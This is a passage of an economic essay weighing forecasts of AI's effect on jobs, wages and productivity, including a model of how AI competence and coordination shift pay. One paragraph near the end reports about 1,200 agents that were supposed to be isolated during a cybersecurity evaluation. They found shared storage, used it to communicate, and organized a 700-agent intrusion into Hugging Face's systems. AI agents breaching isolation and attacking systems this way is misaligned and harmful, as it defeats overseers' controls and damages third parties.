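The obvious alternative explanation is interest rates, which rose sharply in 2022, just before ChatGPT came out. In *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing* (2026), Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply that the occupations most exposed to AI tend to be less sensitive to interest rates. Construction, for example, is very sensitive to rates and has little exposure to AI. Their data on rates are fairly coarse and do not distinguish young workers from older ones. But they also point out that the gap kept widening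 long after rates had peaked, which is hard to attribute to interest rates.

Technology companies also hired heavily during the pandemic, so the fall could be a correction. Brynjolfsson and colleagues answer that, relative to other young workers, those in exposed jobs had returned to roughly their pre-pandemic position by November 2022 and have since fallen well below it. This is a good answer for exposed occupations as a whole, but it is less convincing for developers, because a correction in one occupation might not show up in an average over many.

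A tax change is another possible cause. From 2022, American companies had to spread their deductions for software development over several years instead of taking them at once, which made engineers more expensive to employ until Congress reversed the rule for domestic work in 2025. The gap remains when the researchers leave out technology firms and computer occupations, which the rule would have affected most. But this result doesn't show how much of the fall in developers' employment is due to tax, and the researchers say that the fall has several causes.

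The strongest reason for caution is that the decline becomes significant only in 2024 when they compare young workers in exposed jobs with other workers at the same firm in the same month. This comparison removes the effect of anything that made the whole firm hire less. They accept that other causes explain at least part of the earlier fall. In the 2026 revision, the results of this comparison depend more on how they set it up. The gap also shrinks when they account for education, and it is larger in the ADP data than in national surveys. AI probably explains some of the drop in entry-level hiring, and a growing part of it since 2024, but nobody has a reliable figure for how much.

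### After one year

How close the forecast is to coming true depends partly on what Legg meant by "prior". If he meant before AI tools existed, Kwa's estimate of 2.5 puts Anthropic one doubling away from Legg's ratio. If he meant December 2025, and "a few years" means three, output per engineer would have to grow by about 70% a year. Even respondents to METR's survey, who probably overestimate their gains, reported growth of just over 50% in the year to March 2026 and expected only 25% in the next.

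A few AI companies could plausibly reach Legg's ratio by the end of 2028. Present evidence suggests this is unlikely for ordinary employers, since the firms Chen and Stratton studied had gained 12% at most. Fry's remark about graduates fits the evidence better than Legg's ratio, although the trend she described had begun before they spoke.

That could change quickly if AI takes over review as well. Chen and Stratton found that the bottleneck was people reading code, but their data end in March 2026, eight months before Fable 5.2. Anthropic already has Claude check every proposed code change before it can be merged. When the company tested this system on its past mistakes, it found that Claude would have caught about a third of the bugs behind earlier failures of its website. Human reviewers had missed all of these bugs, but an employer relying on Claude alone would still have let two-thirds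 of them through.

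## How fast the disruption comes

Employers have gone furthest with AI in software, and even there the effect on jobs is hard to measure. Legg expected much of the economy to change more slowly, at least at first. In 2023 he gave Patel a forecast of better models and useful applications in the years to 2028. In that forecast he allowed for some misuse but did not mention jobs.

By December 2025, Legg expected more change than he had before. He forecast that it would be uneven, without massive disruption, but he also told Fry that AI would go from being a useful tool to doing more of the economically valuable work, according to StationLM's transcript. He thought people would then discuss AI more seriously because they would see that it was going to change the structure of the economy.

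Legg's larger forecast was that AI would do a significant fraction of cognitive labor in about ten years. He expected the economy to produce much more, so he was not worried about shortages. He worried about how to share the output when many people's labor is no longer worth much, and he offered Fry no answer beyond asking far more people to work on the question.

Forecasts of a calm next few years and of upheaval after them can both be right if AI's share of the work grows exponentially. Suppose, for illustration, that AI did 1% of all cognitive work in 2025 and that its share doubled every year. It would do 8% in 2028, which might barely show up in economic statistics, and 64% in 2031. Fry compared the situation to March 2020, when experts were warning about the pandemic but the pubs were still full, and Legg agreed that it felt a bit like that. A quiet 2026 would fit both this curve and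 a future in which AI's share stays small, so it would be weak evidence for or against Legg's ten-year forecast.

### The economy one year on

Most American businesses had barely started using AI when Legg made these remarks. In the US Census Bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey, just under 10% of firms were using AI to produce goods or services in August 2025, up from about 4% two years earlier. The survey counts all firms equally, whatever their size, and treats occasional use of AI the same as extensive use, so the figure is best read as a sign of how much room there was for growth.

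US unemployment was 4.0% in November 2026, while hiring stalled and payrolls fell by 6,000, according to HRD America's *November jobs report shows surprise loss of 6,000 U.S. jobs* (2026). An unemployment rate that low rules out massive disruption so far, but not quieter harm, because it counts only people who have no job and are looking for one. A graduate who wanted to be an analyst but works in a café counts as employed. The payroll drop is far smaller than the survey's margin of error, so it is almost uninformative by itself.

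Goldman Sachs counted 208,000 layoffs that companies attributed to AI between May 2023 and October 2026, as reported in Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (2026). That is about 5,000 a month, while US employers lay off or discharge more than 1.5 million people in an ordinary month. The count depends on companies' own explanations and leaves out jobs that employers never advertised. Goldman sees AI weighing on marketing, graphic design, customer service and parts of technology, and it estimates that construction work tied to data centers is 319,000 jobs above trend. AI may therefore have had little effect on total employment while considerably hurting some workers, such as graphic designers, which is roughly the unevenness Legg described.

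If AI were already doing a large share of cognitive work in the United States, output per hour should be growing unusually fast. It grew 2.1% in the year to the third quarter of 2026, at the low end of its range over the past two years, according to the US Bureau of Labor Statistics in *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent* (2026). That is close to the average since the Second World War. Firms often spend time and money reorganizing before a new technology raises their productivity, so growth could still speed up later, but the current rate is hard to reconcile with a transformation already under way.

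The labor share, the part of national income that goes to workers as wages and benefits, is the only figure here that looks historic. It was 49.6% in the same quarter, which puts 2026 on track to be the first year below half since records began in 1929, according to International Business Times' *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy* (2026). The labor share would be expected to fall if machines were replacing paid work, but it falls whenever profits grow faster than pay, and it had been drifting down for decades before ChatGPT. The figure therefore doesn't measure how much AI has contributed to the decline.

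### Two attempts to isolate AI's effect

In *Evaluating the Impact of AI on the Labor Market*, Gimbel, Kinder and colleagues (2025) at the Yale Budget Lab looked for AI's effect on the mix of jobs people do and found no discernible disruption in the 33 months after ChatGPT's release. They used a dissimilarity index, the share of workers who would have to change occupation to restore the mix of an earlier date, and compared this period with the years when computers and the internet were spreading. The mix had changed only about one percentage point more than it had at the same stage of the internet's spread, and part of the shift had begun before ChatGPT came out.

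The index is good at detecting upheaval across the whole economy, but it can miss a collapse in one profession. Software developers are roughly one in a hundred American workers. If four-fifths of them moved into other occupations tomorrow, the index would rise by only about 0.8 points. It also doesn't register when an employer stops hiring juniors in an occupation while adding senior staff.

*Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2025) linked surveys of 25,000 workers at 7,000 Danish workplaces to administrative records of their pay and hours. The surveys, conducted in late 2023 and 2024, covered 11 occupations exposed to AI, including accountants, teachers and software developers. The paper compared changes in pay and hours between workers whose employers encouraged them to use AI chatbots and workers whose employers did not. It found no significant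 effect on pay or hours in any occupation, and ruled out average effects larger than 1%. Workers who used chatbots reported saving about 3% of their working time, or roughly an hour a week.

The Danish records are much better than anything available for the United States, and the result is strong evidence that the chatbots of 2024 had little effect on the people who used them. But the study ended before employers could buy most of today's AI agents. The comparison also cannot detect an effect that reaches every workplace at once. If AI made accounting cheaper everywhere, accountants' pay might fall equally at firms with and without chatbots, and the comparison would show no difference.

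### Why Legg thinks wages may fall first

In October 2026, Legg developed a theory of such market-wide effects with two Google DeepMind colleagues, Andrew Koh and Alex Imas, who directs the company's work on the economics of AGI. They argue in *The Economics of Intelligence* (2026) that AI's economic effects depend on both how skilled AI agents are and how well they coordinate. The mathematics is in their working paper, *Organizing Intelligence* (2026).

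The project compares firms because customers buy from firms. Most benchmarks compare one AI with one person, but a firm can combine a person who codes well and writes badly with another who does the reverse. A thousand copies of one AI model have the same weak points, so extra copies add capacity without filling any gaps. The project also tested human volunteers in fields such as mathematics, science and economics, as described in 新智元's Chinese-language account, *0裁员，专家工资先降30%！DeepMind联创推演AI第一刀* (2026). A person's score in one field barely predicted their score in another, and pairs chosen for complementary strengths outperformed random pairs. This supports the premise that people's abilities are uneven enough for teams to benefit from combining them. It is much weaker evidence about companies, where people also have to agree on what to do.

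The working paper separates competence, which is skill at tasks, from coordination, which is how well workers combine as a firm grows. In its main example, output per worker in a firm of m workers is

F/m = L × e^(1.75m/(1+m)) × (1+m)^(c−1)

where L is the firm's competence and c is the average coordination score of its workers. The second factor is the gain from dividing up the work, which comes quickly and then levels off. The third is the cost of keeping everyone in step, which keeps growing as long as c is below 1. Output per worker therefore peaks at a best size of

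m* = 1.75/(1−c) − 1

The best size is six people when c is 0.75, between 16 and 17 when c is 0.9, and 174 when c is 0.99. Once c passes 1, there is no best size, because each added worker makes the others more productive. Greater competence raises output at every size but doesn't change the best size.

The example has 14 workers. Six coders score 9 at coding and 1 at writing, and six writers score the reverse. Two coordinators score 1 at both but are very good at helping others work together. A firm's competence is the harmonic mean of its average coding and writing scores, so a low average in either skill reduces it sharply. A firm of coders alone scores only 1.8, while an equal mix of coders and writers scores 5. The best arrangement is two firms of seven, each with three coders, three writers and a coordinator. Coders and writers then earn 4.15 each and coordinators 2.41, in units of the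 cost of running one copy of an AI.

An AI then becomes available that is only as good as the average of these people working alone. The human teams make 13 units per person, compared with about 5 for each AI copy, but anyone can run as many copies as they like. At 5 units per copy, AI firms can produce a unit for about 0.2, and they keep entering the market until the price falls from 0.3 to about 0.2. All 14 people keep their jobs, but specialists' pay falls by 30%.

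Imas and colleagues call this stage minimal AGI. They describe three more stages, which differ in whether AI outperforms the best humans at tasks and whether its coordination is above 1.

| Stage | AI's task skills | AI's coordination | The 14 workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | – | – | All employed; specialists earn 4.15, coordinators 2.41 |
| Minimal AGI | Average human | Average human | All employed; specialists earn 2.90, coordinators 1.30 |
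| Supercompetent | Above every human | No higher than 1 | All employed; specialists earn 0.39, coordinators 0.48 |
| Supercooperative | Not above the best human at everything | Above 1 | Specialists employed, some coordinators not |
| Superintelligence | Above every human | Above 1 and every human | Specialists employed, coordinators not |

In the last two stages, one giant AI firm serves the largest market, and people keep working only in a small one. The last row describes an AI that has only just become superintelligent, and the paper makes no claim about employment beyond that point.

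Imas concluded in a Substack note, posting as aleximas, that AI's impact will probably show up in wages before it shows up in employment or market structure. The working paper is more cautious, and repeats that its scenarios follow from assumptions and are not forecasts. The results depend heavily on the assumption that people in the example can get only 0.25 outside these firms, so they accept very large pay cuts and stay. With that figure at 1, employment can collapse. In one case, AI's skills improve gradually inside a firm that employs both people and AI, and the number of specialists there declines smoothly to zero while their pay stays the same. In another, AI's coordination improves, and all 12 specialists lose their jobs at once when coordination reaches about 0.85, because firms made up only of AI have become cheaper than theirs.

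Real employers seldom cut the pay of existing staff by 30%. They find it easier to hire fewer people, so employment may well fall before pay does, at least for newcomers. The weak employment of young Americans in exposed occupations looks more like this than like a pay cut. The fall in pay is also less severe than it seems in one respect, because the price of what the specialists make falls by about a third too. They could buy as much of their own product as before, but less of anything whose price had not fallen, such as housing. But the example keeps the cost of running an AI fixed. If that cost halved, the price that AI firms could charge would also halve, and pay would fall further.

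The model helps reconcile Legg's early date for minimal AGI with his forecast of a fairly calm few years, if calm is judged by the number of people in work. A specialist who had lost 30% of their pay would probably not call the period calm. The model also changes his picture of the later period, because it allows a long gradual change to end in a sudden one. In his remarks to Fry, Legg described unevenness between fields but gave no reason to expect a jump.

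It also suggests measuring how well AI agents coordinate. Imas and colleagues collect evidence that current agents do this badly. Teams of agents failed 41% to 87% of tasks in one set of tests, and adding agents to step-by-step planning made the results 39% to 70% worse in another. In the paper's most vivid example, from July 2026, about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another during a cybersecurity evaluation found a shared storage area, used it as a message board, and organized a 700-agent intrusion into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face. The paper treats this as a breakdown because the agents were not doing what they had been told to do. But they also coordinated on a large scale, which makes the example less reassuring than the paper suggests.

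### Slower and faster forecasts

Narayanan expects the change to take longer than Legg does, though he too compares AI to the Industrial Revolution. He argues that an invention takes time to affect the economy because someone has to turn it into products, and then people and organizations have to change how they work, which is usually the slow part. He bases this argument on *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay he wrote with Sayash Kapoor, which uses electricity as an example. Electricity took nearly 40 years after the first power stations to show up clearly in productivity. Factory owners had to redesign their buildings and retrain their workers before electric motors were much better than steam.

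Narayanan would expect the ordinary productivity figures of 2026, but so would Legg. The electricity comparison is weaker for work done on a laptop, because nobody has to rebuild an office to use AI. Trust, legal responsibility and habit still slow employers down, but these delays mostly protect workers at firms that are reluctant to change. In Legg's model, the sudden collapse happens when new AI firms undercut the old ones before they adapt. Whether that could happen depends on how easily the new firms could get licenses, insurance and customers, which the model leaves out.

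Narayanan also qualifies his claim, saying it holds unless there is a break with the past, such as AI that improves itself. His advice to workers depends on the same claim. He warns that people who expect to be replaced, and so concentrate on making money quickly, may waste the best years for learning to work with AI. That risk is real, but people who spend those years learning skills that AI soon devalues will also regret it, so his advice is sound only if his forecast is right.

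In May 2025, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, forecast much faster disruption. He told Axios that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years and raise US unemployment to between 10% and 20%. The early end of that range passed in May 2026 with neither change visible in the statistics, and the late end is May 2030. For unemployment to rise from November's 4.0% to even 10% by then, about 10 million more Americans would have to become unemployed. That is about 240,000 a month, compared with the roughly 5,000 layoffs a month that Goldman counted.

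If present trends continued steadily, Amodei would therefore be badly wrong. But he predicted an acceleration, and AI's ability to complete freelance projects rose about sixteenfold in the 13 months to November 2026. The evidence also fits his claim about entry-level jobs better than his claim about unemployment. Young people's employment in exposed occupations has fallen by roughly a tenth, though AI accounts for only part of that. Legg and Amodei disagree most about the period up to 2028. If unemployment is still near 4% at the end of that year, Legg will have been right about the next few years, and there will be about 17 months left for Amodei's forecast to come true.
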